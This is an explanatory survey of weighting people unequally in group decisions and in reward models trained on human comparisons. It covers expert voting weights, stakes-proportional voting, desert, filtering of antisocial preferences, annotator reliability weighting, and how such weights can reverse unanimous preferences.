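The case for unequal weights is clearest when people are trying to establish a fact. Suppose several people vote on whether a mountain pass is open. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both mistakes are equally bad. Voter i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is true, and the voters err independently. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, derive the best way to combine such votes.

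Let A be the voters who answer "open" and B those who answer "closed". If the pass is open, everyone in A is right and everyone in B is wrong, so the probability of these votes is the product of pᵢ over A times the product of 1 − pᵢ over B. If the pass is closed, A and B swap places in the formula. "Open" is the better answer when the first probability is larger. Dividing both by the product of 1 − pᵢ over all voters and taking logarithms turns this condition into

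Σ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) over A > Σ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) over B.

Each voter's weight is therefore the logarithm of their odds of being right. An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of log 9, or 2.20, and an accuracy of 0.6 gives log 1.5, or 0.41. One expert outweighs five of the weaker voters, whose weights total 2.03, but not six, whose weights total 2.43. If the expert answers "open" and five weaker voters answer "closed", the chance that the pass is open is only 54%.

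If the five weaker voters all repeat the same guidebook, their votes are not independent. Together they provide only one vote's worth of evidence, so their combined weight should be 0.41. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

The best rule can even go against a unanimous vote. Nitzan and Paroush's full theorem adds one term for how likely each answer was beforehand and another for how bad each mistake is. If setting out for a closed pass is ten times as bad as missing an open one, the second term is −log 10, or −2.30. When five voters with an accuracy of 0.6 all answer "open", the total is 2.03 − 2.30 = −0.27, so the group should stay away, even though the pass has an 88% chance of being open. This overrides nobody's preference, because the five voted on a fact,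 and all of them may prefer to stay away once they know the odds.

Nitzan and Paroush's earlier paper, *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), assumes that the voters, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments, have identical objectives and differ only in how well they identify the right means. Ana and Ben's preference for plan Y over plan X is a different kind of input. Ana's knowledge of the mountains is no reason to choose X against both their wishes, unless it shows that they are mistaken about what one of the trips would be like.

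A developer can use Ana's knowledge without giving her interests more weight. Suppose Ana is 90% accurate about whether X's pass is open and Ben is 60% accurate. Ana thinks it is closed and Ben thinks it is open, so the chance that it is open is 1.5 / (1.5 + 9), or one in seven. If X is worth 10 to Ana when the pass is open and 3 when it is closed, and worth 2 to Ben when it is open and 1 when it is closed, their expected utilities are 4 and about 1.14. Ana's answer counts for over five times as much as Ben's in the estimate, but the developer can still add their expected utilities with fixed, equal weights.

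In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) make a similar distinction when they reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. They argue that knowing more does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests, and that experts should gain influence by persuading voters with reasons. They do accept giving better-informed people extra power when everyone has the same interests.

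They treat moral competence, the ability to recognise and act on one's own and others' interests, as a threshold. Someone well below it, such as a small child, keeps a full claim to have their interests represented, but a trustee exercises some or all of that person's share of power. Above the threshold everyone counts equally, because no publicly acceptable measure could rank them and a low official rating would humiliate people. The threshold doesn't vary with the option, so it doesn't threaten unanimity.

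### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would replace equal power with power in proportion to stakes, meaning how much a decision affects each person's interests. Their case is strongest when a majority with little to gain can impose a heavy loss on a minority. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of the college-application chatbot, leaving out the Pell Grant won by 80 votes to 20, although each user in the minority had ten times as much at stake. With votes weighted by stakes, the omission loses by 200 to 80.

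They also argue that equal votes can be disrespectful, because they subject the people most affected by a decision to the will of people who hardly care about it. The principle of proportionality also gives individuals control over matters that affect only them and leaves local decisions to local residents. On this view, it is the basis for both majority voting and individual rights.

Weighting by stakes sounds like a departure from adding up utilities, but for votes on pairs of options it gives the same result. When the group compares x with y, give person i a weight of |uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)|. Count a vote for y as +1 and a vote for x as −1. If everyone votes for what is better for them, the weight times the vote is just uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x), so the result of the ballot is

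Σ uᵢ(y) − Σ uᵢ(x).

So y wins exactly when its unweighted total is higher. The weights change from pair to pair, but they cannot override a unanimous preference or produce a cycle. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version, which first transforms each person's interests so that gains to the worse off count more.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have utilities of 3, 1 and 0 under plan P, 0, 3 and 2 under plan Q, and 2, 0 and 4 under plan R:

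| Comparison | One vote each | Votes weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|
| P against Q | Q wins 2–1 | Q wins 4–3 |
| Q against R | R wins 2–1 | R wins 4–3 |
| R against P | P wins 2–1 | R wins 4–2 |

Equal votes produce a cycle, but weighted votes rank R above Q and Q above P, which matches their totals of 6, 5 and 4.

The weights have to multiply votes. If the developer already has utilities and multiplies their differences by these weights, intensity counts twice. P then beats Q by 9 to 8, Q beats R by 9 to 8, and R beats P by 16 to 2, which is again a cycle, but in the opposite direction.

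A stake also has to be measured between two options. If a developer asks an AI judge how much one plan affects Ana, the answer depends on an unstated alternative, such as staying at home. Suppose staying at home is worth 0 to everyone, and each person's weight is their share of the total utility that a plan provides. A plan worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben gives Ana all the weight and scores 10. A plan worth 11 to Ana and 5 to Ben is better for both, but it scores (11/16) · 11 + (5/16) · 5, or about 9.1, because Ben's lower utility now has weight in the average.

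Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed when stakes are known, because a stake indicates how much someone will gain or lose but not which option they favour. They are answering the objection that anyone who could measure stakes this precisely would already know the best option. A developer may know that a housing policy matters far more to tenants than to visitors without knowing which version tenants want. Rough weights still help in such cases, although errors in them can bring cycles back. If an AI judge estimates everyone's utilities, those estimates already include how much each person gains or loses and which option they favour, so weighting them by stakes is no improvement on a plain sum.

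Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, study how much this partial information helps. They measure a voting rule's distortion, which is how bad the winner can be for total welfare because the rule has limited information about utilities. Distortion is unbounded without further assumptions, but reweighting voters by their stakes makes it possible to derive bounds.

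Unequal votes may still seem to set some people above others. The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson express this worry as a demand for an equal say. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that people with different stakes can still relate as equals when their votes are unequal. This reply seems more convincing for weights based on stakes than it would be for weights based on competence, since a person with a small stake in one decision may have a large one in the next.

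### Desert and conduct

The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that justice should favour the more deserving as well as the worse off. In his example, two people are equally badly off, and there is enough aid for only one. Smith has lived prudently but had an accident, while Jones has squandered every advantage. Many people think Smith should get the aid.

Feldman (1997), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, similarly wanted to answer the objection that utilitarianism ignores justice, so he made the value of pleasure and pain depend on what the recipient deserves. On his principles, positive desert makes pleasure better and pain worse, while negative desert makes pleasure less good and pain less bad. Desert can depend on past effort, moral worth, rights, or having already had too much or too little pleasure.

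Critics found two theories in Feldman's account of desert. The first, which Persson (1997) calls the merit-idea in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, is that pleasure is worth more when the recipient deserves more. The second, the fit-idea, is that an outcome is better the more closely people's pleasure matches what they deserve. Arrhenius, in *Desert as Fit*, shows that Feldman switches between them. Feldman assigns a value of −49 to the life of someone who deserves 100 units of pleasure and gets one, which contradicts his principle that positive desert makes pleasure better. Arrhenius also reports two objections from Carlson (1997), in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*. Feldman's theory can favour giving some people more than they deserve and others less, even when there is exactly enough to give everyone what they deserve. It can also favour unequal shares among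 equally deserving people.

Arrhenius repairs this by adding a separate value for the fit between pleasure and desert to the total of pleasure. A mismatch lowers this value, and each further unit lowers it by more. This meets both of Carlson's requirements, but it can violate Pareto even when nobody's desert changes. Suppose Ana deserves 10 units of pleasure and Ben deserves 2, and the penalty for each person is twice the square of the mismatch. Outcome X gives them exactly what they deserve, so it is worth 12. Outcome Y gives each of them one unit more, so it is worth 14 − 2 − 2 = 10 and ranks below X, although both people are better off. A smaller penalty would have favoured Y, but no argument about fit itself rules out the larger one.

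The merit-idea is safer. Adler (2016), in *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, considers scores that give priority to both the worse off and the more deserving, and shows that they respect Pareto as long as each person is equally deserving under every option. The trouble starts when conduct differs between options. In Adler's illustration, the score multiplies each person's desert by the square root of their well-being. Suppose Ana would do all the planning for X and Ben would do it for Y, and whoever does the work has a desert level of 3 while the other has 2:

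| Plan | Ana | Ben | Desert-adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (10 and 2) | 3 · √10 = 9.49 | 2 · √2 = 2.83 | **12.32** |
| Y (11 and 3) | 2 · √11 = 6.63 | 3 · √3 = 5.20 | 11.83 |

Both travellers are better off under Y, after allowing for the work, but X has the higher total because the harder-working traveller is also the happier one. If Ana did the planning either way, Y would score 13.41 and win.

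Adler finds no attractive way to keep desert. It could be used only to break ties in well-being, but then it would have almost no influence. It could instead count as part of a person's well-being. But if being deserving counts as an advantage, deserving people are already better off in that respect, and so have a *weaker* claim to help. If it counts as a disadvantage, making people less deserving counts as an improvement. Adler concludes that desert should not affect the strength of people's claims of justice, but allows that it may matter morally in some other way.

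The remaining way to avoid the Pareto violation is to treat each person's desert as fixed. Adler calls this absurd as a general theory, since people can become more or less deserving. It is less absurd for an assistant, which could give Ana a weight based on her conduct up to now and use it for both plans. But a plan would then get no credit in the score for the good conduct it would bring about. A defender of desert might instead accept the violation and say that the world is better when happiness goes to those who earn it. That is coherent as a view about the world, but an assistant working for Ana and Ben could not use it to justify X to either of them.

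### Is extra weight a reward?

Salonia (2025), in *Meritocracy as an End and as a Means*, distinguishes two criteria that people often conflate when discussing merit. A merit criterion determines who is more meritorious, and a reward criterion determines which outcomes are more rewarding for a given person. The reward may be welfare, consumption or a medal. A rule is meritocratic if greater merit leads to a more rewarding outcome.

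By this standard, weight in a score is not itself a reward. With fixed weights, extra weight cannot hurt the person who gets it. If raising only Ana's weight makes the assistant switch from one plan to another, the new plan must have gained more from the change, which means Ana likes it better. Option-dependent weights remove this guarantee. Suppose Ana and Ben count equally at first, so that X scores 6 and Y scores 7. The developer then learns that Ana knows X's mountains and raises her weight there to 0.9, lowering Ben's to 0.1. X now scores 9.2 and wins, so Ana's expertise leaves her with 10 instead of 11.

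Salonia also distinguishes people who value rewarding merit as an end, as desert theorists do, from those who value it as a means to something else, such as efficiency. If it is a means, it can be tested by whether it achieves its purpose. Salonia's main example is a proportional rule, under which each person's share of a group's output equals their share of the labour.

This rule can leave everyone worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben together produce 4√L units of goods from L units of labour, and each unit of labour reduces the worker's utility by one. If each chooses the best amount of labour given what the other does, each works 4.5 units. They produce 12, take 6 each and have a utility of 1.5 each. If each had worked 2 units, they would have produced 8, taken 4 each and had a utility of 2 each. Each works too much because extra labour also wins a larger share of the other's output. The merit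 criterion (work more) and the reward criterion (consume more) both seem reasonable, but linking them creates the incentive to overwork.

Building the Pareto principle into the merit criterion does little to distinguish people by merit. Salonia considers a criterion under which an action is more meritorious when it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In an ordinary economy of private goods, everyone prefers such improvements, so this criterion ranks nobody above anybody else.

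### Preferences that should not count

A developer may object to some of a person's motives without wanting to give that person less weight. In his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian should exclude antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. His reason was that utilitarianism, as he understood it, rests on goodwill towards everyone. On his view, someone with such preferences still belongs to the moral community, and their other preferences keep the same weight.

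Suppose Ana and Ben envy each other. A hotel can give both of them good rooms, worth 5 to each, or poor rooms, worth 4 to each. Each also gets 2 units of satisfaction from seeing the other in a poor room:

| Rooms | Utility to each, with envy | Utility to each, without envy |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | **5** |
| Poor | **6** | 4 |

Both people prefer the poor rooms. Harsanyi's filter removes their envy and chooses the good rooms. This choice violates Pareto for their actual preferences but satisfies it for the preferences left after filtering, as it always will when the weights are positive and fixed. If the filter is expressed as a weight on actual utilities, each person's weight is 1 for the good rooms and 2/3 for the poor rooms, so the weight depends on the option.

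A broader filter would remove every preference about what other people do in their private lives. In Sen's story of the book, Lewd would then read it and Prude would not, because their shared wish that Prude read it instead would no longer count. That settles the conflict between rights and unanimity in favour of rights. But Lewd and Prude are meddling, which is milder than malice, and few people would want to erase the preferences that parents or friends have about the lives of those close to them.

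Adler's general statement of the Pareto principle helps explain what these filters do, because it leaves open how to rank options from each person's point of view. The ranking might use well-being, resources, capabilities or everything the person wants. Each choice gives a different Pareto principle, and a rule can satisfy one while violating another.

This flexibility is dangerous because any merit-weighted score satisfies Pareto if we redefine each person's utility as their weight times their old utility. With the expertise weights from the original trip, Ana's new utility would be 9 for X and 1.1 for Y. But nobody believes that Y is worse for Ana, who knows both plans and prefers Y. A filter is defensible only if the utilities it leaves plausibly describe how good each option is for the person, or what that person can fairly ask for. Harsanyi can defend excluding envy on this basis, but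 his exclusion of resentment is harder to defend because people often resent real injustices.

### Ranking values by judged wisdom

*What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) applies a merit criterion to values. A language model interviews people about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult prompt, and summarises what each of them thinks a person should pay attention to in that situation. Participants then see pairs of these values and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other would become wiser. The moves they agree on form a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from less wise to wiser values in a given context. A developer would then train the model to follow the wisest values.

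In a trial, 500 Americans used this process on three divisive prompts, including one about abortion. About 89% felt the process represented them well. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had named these women as experts in advance. The process can therefore give experience more influence without giving anyone a larger vote, which avoids much of Brighouse and Fleurbaey's objection to ranking people by moral competence.

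The graph doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a unanimous preference between replies. All the participants might prefer a chatbot that tells a worried teenager what to do, yet agree that it would be wiser to help her work out what she wants. A model that follows the graph then gives a reply that none of them initially preferred. If every participant judged the second value wiser, each has supplied a reason to set aside their own first preference. But if only some of them compared the two values, following the graph overrides the others' preferences because of judgments they didn't make.

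As long as the context is the user's prompt, the same values apply to every possible reply, so a reply that serves all of them better still ranks higher. If the developer lets a draft reply change the context, they may score different drafts on different values. For instance, mentioning a clinic could turn a question about feelings into one about medicine. A draft that serves every value better can then rank below one scored on values that are easier to satisfy.

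## Merit-weighted reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers who weight annotators by merit usually weight them by reliability, meaning how carefully or competently they label. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does not account for reliability because it ignores who supplied each label. According to *PEBS* (2026), which proposes calibrating each rater separately, pooling labels this way fits the reward model to an average rater who matches no individual annotator.

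A developer can instead multiply each annotator's part of the loss by a weight wₖ:

loss = −Σₖ wₖ · Σ log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The inner sum runs over annotator k's comparisons, with y the reply they chose and z the reply they rejected. A weight of 3 has the same effect as entering each of that person's labels three times. A more flexible version lets the weight depend on the comparison as well:

loss = −Σₖ Σ wₖ(y,z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

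With this version, a doctor could count for more whenever one of the two replies recommends a drug.

### Why one weight per annotator is safe

Suppose every annotator compares every pair of replies, and the reward model can give any reply any score. If reply a beats b more often than it loses to b, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other reply, then no best fit scores b above a. This follows from a result that Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) prove in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*.

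If the best fit did score b higher, swapping the two scores would fit the a–b labels better, since most of them favour a. It would also fit the comparisons with other replies better, because the reply with the stronger record would then have the higher score. So the original fit could not have been the best one. The argument requires only that a larger lead in score makes a win more likely, so it also works for the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve where Bradley–Terry uses a logistic one.

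If everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply still gets more total wins when we multiply each person's labels by a fixed positive weight, by the same argument as before. The fitted reward model ranks replies by total wins, as the Borda count does, so it ranks the preferred reply strictly higher.

Noothigattu and colleagues include the condition about other replies because a simpler rule can be too strict. Under that rule, a reply that beats another and never loses to it should not score lower. If a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once, the simpler rule forces all three to tie, although the data clearly favour a over b. In their *Author Response* to the paper's reviewers, they call their condition demanding but appropriate when the data pool many people's comparisons.

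### A unanimous preference that the fit reverses

That condition can fail if an annotator's weight depends on the replies. Suppose annotator 1 ranks four replies c, d, a, b from best to worst, and annotator 2 ranks them a, b, c, d. Both prefer a to b. The developer considers annotator 1 the expert on a and annotator 2 the expert on b, and makes the two weights on each pair add up to one:

| Pair | Annotator 1's weight | Annotator 2's weight | Weighted result |
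|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Any | Any | a wins 1 to 0 |
| a and c | 0.9 | 0.1 | c wins 0.9 to 0.1 |
| a and d | 0.9 | 0.1 | d wins 0.9 to 0.1 |
| b and c | 0.1 | 0.9 | b wins 0.9 to 0.1 |
| b and d | 0.1 | 0.9 | b wins 0.9 to 0.1 |
| c and d | Any | Any | c wins 1 to 0 |

In total, c has 2.0 wins, b has 1.8, a has 1.2 and d has 1.0. The fitted scores follow the same order, at roughly 0.54, 0.32, −0.32 and −0.54. The reward model therefore predicts that b beats a in 65% of comparisons, although neither annotator prefers b to a.

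At the start of training, all four scores are zero and the model predicts that every comparison is even. The unanimous result pushes a's score up by 0.5 and b's down by 0.5. But a's results against c and d each push its score down by 0.4, while b's results against them each push its score up by 0.4. The net push is 0.3 down for a and 0.3 up for b.

Annotator 1 prefers c and d to a and b, and annotator 2 prefers a and b to c and d. Because annotator 1 mostly decides how a does against c and d, and annotator 2 mostly decides how b does, their disagreement creates a difference between the scores of a and b. Their agreement on a and b does little to offset this, since a unanimous result counts as 1 to 0, only slightly stronger than 0.9 to 0.1. If each annotator had the same weight on every pair, a would lead b by exactly one win, however the developer divided the weight between them.

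The weighted results also form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The fitted scores must contradict at least one of these results, and here they contradict the one that nobody disputes.

The reversal requires the expert's weight to exceed 0.75. That sounds high, but the threshold falls as the number of replies grows. With m replies in the position of c and d, a gets 1 + m(1 − w) wins against b and these replies, where w is the expert's weight, and b gets m · w. So b overtakes a once

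w > ½ + 1/(2m).

With ten such replies, any weight above 0.55 is enough. This is a worst case, because the annotators disagree completely about how a and b compare with the others, and every weight is tilted in the harmful direction. Still, it shows that nearly equal weights offer little protection when there are many replies.

Collecting more labels comparing a and b would help. In the four-reply case, a regains the higher score once that pair counts more than 1.6 times as much as each of the others. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that adding a label ranking a above b can never lower a's score relative to any other reply. But the developer would have to know which pairs need more labels.

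### Specialists as hidden weights

The same reversal can happen with the ordinary, unweighted loss. Suppose annotator 1 labels nine in ten of the comparisons of a with c and d, and annotator 2 labels nine in ten of the comparisons of b with c and d. The weighted results in the table are now the shares of labels that each reply wins, so the fit gives the same scores. In the earlier four-hotel example, only Ana compared K with its rivals and only Ben compared L with them, which is the extreme case, with weights of 1 and 0.

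*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains why the two procedures are equivalent. It shows that the Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus an average mismatch between the share of labels that one reply wins and the share that the model predicts, with each pair counted in proportion to how often it appears in the data. The loss therefore depends on the data only through these shares and frequencies, so a 90% share has the same effect whether it comes from a stated weight or a work schedule.

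There are good reasons to give comparisons to specialists, and assigning them by *prompt* is harmless here. If doctors label every pair of replies to medical questions, the same people judge all the replies to each question. Assigning people by *reply* can distort the scores. For example, one team might compare a new model's replies with a set of reference replies, while another team compares a rival model's replies with the same set. If the first team likes the reference replies more than the second team does, the new model's replies get lower scores, even if both teams would prefer them to the rival's.

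Pukdee and colleagues' result also suggests a way to check for reversals. If some set of scores can reproduce the shares for every compared pair, an unrestricted fit with enough data finds it, and the reply that wins most of a pair's direct comparisons gets the higher score. A reversal therefore shows up as a gap between the observed and predicted shares. In the four-reply example, a wins 100% of its comparisons with b, but the model predicts 35%. A developer can look for such gaps only in pairs that people have compared directly.

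Another solution is to fit a separate model for each person. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a food-rescue organisation whose stakeholders compared possible recipients of donated food. The system's designers fitted one model to each stakeholder's comparisons, then combined the models' predicted rankings with the Borda count. Because the models predict everyone's view on every pair, fixed weights on people are safe again. However, the guarantee applies only to predicted preferences, and the predictions may be poor for someone who has labelled only a few pairs.

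### Learning how far to trust each annotator

A developer who wants to weight reliable annotators more heavily first has to estimate their reliability. Many methods do this by adding one number per person to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(annotator k prefers y to z) = σ(αₖ · (r(y) − r(z))).

If αₖ is large and positive, annotator k nearly always picks the higher-scoring reply. If it is zero, they choose at random, and if it is negative, they tend to pick the lower-scoring reply. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), Shejole and colleagues estimate such a number between −1 and 1 for each worker, jointly with the scores. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also models each rater's quality, with closed-form updates.

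*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to simulated robots and other control tasks. Its method learns a shared reward model and a trust value for each expert. An expert's trust rises when their labels agree with the current reward model and falls when they disagree. If it becomes negative, the method reverses the expert's labels, so that a label preferring y to z counts as evidence for z. The method also multiplies each expert's loss by a weight proportional to the absolute value of their trust, which further reduces the influence of random labellers.

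The labels alone can't show which experts are the reliable ones. Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so three reliable experts and one saboteur look the same as three saboteurs and one reliable expert. Hosseini and colleagues settle this by starting all the rewards at zero and all the trust values equal, which lets the majority set the direction. In simulations with 200 random seeds, this start was compared with a large random one on how often the learned reward pointed the right way:

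| Experts | Start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. It then trained simulated robots on labels from four experts, one of them reversed. On a task of sweeping an object into a target, it succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a system trained on the true reward. Ordinary training with equal weights stayed near zero.

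Each expert has one trust value for all comparisons. If every trust value is positive and every expert compares every pair, the swapping argument still applies, because raising a reply's score makes each expert more likely to choose it. But in these experiments each expert labelled different pairs, so the problem of hidden weights remains. Hosseini and colleagues measured whether the system recovered the true reward and performed its task, but not whether it followed unanimous preferences. Each simulated expert followed the true reward, reversed it or guessed, so none had tastes of their own.

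If an expert has negative trust, the fitted reward can contradict a unanimous preference even when every expert compares every pair of replies. Suppose two experts with a trust of 1 rank four replies c, d, a, b. A third has a trust of −1 because of their record on other prompts, but ranks these replies a, c, d, b. All three prefer a to b. The negative trust reverses the third ranking to b, d, c, a, which gives three wins to b and none to a. The other two experts each give one win to a and none to b. Reply b therefore leads by 3 wins to 2, and the fitted reward puts it above a.

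A more basic objection applies when the experts are judging what they like. Someone whose tastes are the opposite of the majority's supplies the same labels as a saboteur. Reversing their labels gives their preferences a negative weight, so a reply scores higher because they dislike it. Reversing labels makes sense if the experts are all trying to report how well a robot has opened a door, but it is hard to justify when people want different things from a chatbot.

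Learned reliability estimates can also be inaccurate. *REALM* (2026) trains language models on noisy labels and learns one expertise value per annotator without seeing any correct answers. It ranked the annotators correctly in all fifteen main tests. On four datasets with more than two possible answers, it estimated the reliable annotator's expertise at 0.81 to 0.99, against a true value of 0.9. On PIQA, where questions have only two possible answers, that estimate fell to 0.28. Pairwise comparisons also have only two answers, so developers may need other evidence before they can use such estimates as weights.

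Some methods let an annotator's reliability vary. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for understanding emotions, estimates each annotator's reliability separately for each emotional dimension, and separately for the emotions people express and those they evoke. This doesn't cause violations of unanimity on any one question, because an annotator's reliability is the same for all the items they compare on that question. Hosseini and colleagues describe a method by Czempin and colleagues in which expertise depends on the situation. If the situation is the user's prompt, the weights are likewise the same for every reply to it.

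Other methods weight individual labels. Hosseini and colleagues cite RAPL, which weights each preference judgement by its estimated reliability, and RE-PO, which also estimates whether each label is correct. These weights can differ between annotators and between pairs of replies to the same prompt, so they can produce the pattern in the four-reply example. Whether they often do has to be tested, and an improvement in average accuracy would not show it.

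### Consistency tests and attentive users

A company can test annotators' reliability directly instead of inferring it from disagreement. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that an annotator labels a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. They consider two ways to estimate η.

The usual way to check an annotator is to have an expert relabel some of their comparisons and count how often the two agree. This works badly when people legitimately disagree. If 60% of people prefer one reply, and the annotator and the expert are each like a random member of the population, even a perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% for an annotator who flips a coin. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, reliable expert checks would need roughly 100 to 500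 comparisons per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions.

Their alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice without telling the reader of the labels anything about the right answer. The chance that an annotator gives the same label both times is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ is the chance that even a careful annotator guesses on the second showing. If δ is 0.1 and someone repeats their label on 86% of the duplicates, η is 0.8. With 100 duplicates, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.08. The test doesn't penalise unusual tastes, because it compares people only with themselves. On the other hand, an annotator who always picks the longer reply passes perfectly.

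Liu and colleagues use the result to set pay, not to weight the loss. Their model gives each annotator one value of η for all comparisons, so a developer who used it as a weight would give each annotator a fixed weight. They evaluate how accurately the test measures quality and how well different contracts encourage quality, but they don't consider unanimity in either analysis.

Chatbot companies can't easily test their ordinary users in this way. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Let p be the share of the whole population that prefers the stronger model's reply. A user with attentiveness η then chooses that reply with probability

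½ + η · (p − ½).

Attentive users should favour the stronger model, while careless ones should choose each model about half the time. The method estimates one attentiveness value per user and drops the users with the lowest values.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, keeping the 80% who seemed most attentive. They trained a language model on the labels and measured how often its replies beat those of the original model:

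| Prompts | Mix of users | All labels | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Two types | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Gradual range | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Two types | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Gradual range | 67% | 68% |

Filtering depends on the gap between the two models. When both replies came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although removing users according to their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

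Dropping a user gives them a weight of zero on everything. The remaining users still share any preference that all the users share, so with complete comparisons, dropping users respects weak Pareto. It can violate strong Pareto, since it ignores preferences that only the dropped users hold. Cai and Li suggest that future versions could filter individual labels instead, because users may read long replies less carefully. That would catch more careless labels, but it would also let a person's weight depend on the replies.

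Cai and Li's experiment couldn't test how the method handles differences in taste, because the same reward model supplied every simulated user's careful answers. Real users who answer carefully may still prefer the weaker model's replies. Cai and Li note that a fully attentive user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time produces the same data as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 in a population that always prefers it. Their main analysis avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the average preference for the stronger model is known and is the same for all users. If that assumption is wrong, the filter can misclassify users with unusual tastes as careless.

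### When careless labels should count for less

The best defence of these methods is that they reduce the weight of random answers, not of anyone's preferences. A random answer expresses no preference, so reducing its influence brings the reward model closer to what people want. This is right if all the annotators are trying to report the same thing. More careful annotators then provide better evidence, and should count for more for the same reason that more accurate voters get larger log-odds weights on factual questions.

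The case for weighting people's labels by merit is weaker if their tastes differ. Random labels favour each reply equally often, so they dilute a person's preferences without reversing them. Suppose Ana labels every comparison carefully, while Ben labels half of them carefully and the rest at random. In unweighted data, Ben's preferences already have half as much influence as Ana's. Giving his labels half the weight reduces this to a quarter. To give both people equal influence, the developer would have to count Ben's labels twice, which would make the fit noisier. A fixed positive weight on Ben's labels preserves the preferences he shares with Ana, but weighting by merit favours Ana's preferences when they disagree because she was more diligent.

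A reward model can fail to follow a unanimous preference when annotators judge some replies more carefully than others. In the earlier example with four replies, say both annotators label every pair with equal weights. Annotator 1 compares a with c and d carefully, but flips a coin when comparing b with them. Annotator 2 does the reverse, and both are careful on the remaining pairs. On average, a and b then get 1.5 wins each, so they tie even though both annotators prefer a. If the developer replaces the coin flips with more labels from whichever annotator was careful on that pair, a has one win and b has two. The fit then puts b clearly above a, even though every label is now careful and honest.

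So the defence holds when carelessness is random and doesn't depend on which reply is involved, and when the annotators either share a preference or each keep a single positive weight. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give reasons to doubt that inconsistency is just random noise. In about 20% of the pairs they examined from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the same annotator gave identical or very similar material scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

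In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering out inconsistent annotators to improve data quality could therefore make a reward model considerably stricter.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. Random answering might explain part of this, because people who pick ratings at random average 50, which lowers the average for any prompt that careful people rate much higher. But they report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a reworded version of the same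 request at 0. Such a person may be paying attention but have no settled view, in which case it is unclear which rating, if either, to keep. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce better reward models.

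## AI judges that weigh stakeholders while they score

A developer can read and dispute the weights in a merit-weighted loss. An AI judge that gives a plan one score for a whole group also has to decide how much each person counts, but nobody sees the weights it uses, and they may change from one plan to the next. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba and Beihang University tested how steady such scores are and proposed a way to keep the weights fixed.

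They took five real requests for group trips and expanded each to 2, 3, 5 and 8 travellers. For each combination they prepared a high-, a medium- and a low-quality plan, making 60 plans in total. They then rewrote each plan 55 times, producing five versions for each of eleven kinds of change. Some versions changed the order in which the plan discusses the travellers, or moved the evidence that it serves one of them badly. Others paraphrased the text or changed its headings and bullet points. To keep the content the same, the team first extracted each plan's facts, prices and satisfied constraints into a structured record and based the rewrites on it.

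Three judges (Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored the versions from 1 to 10, with random sampling switched off. Each also scored the unchanged plan five times. Gemini gave it the same score every time, so all the variation in its scores came from the wording.

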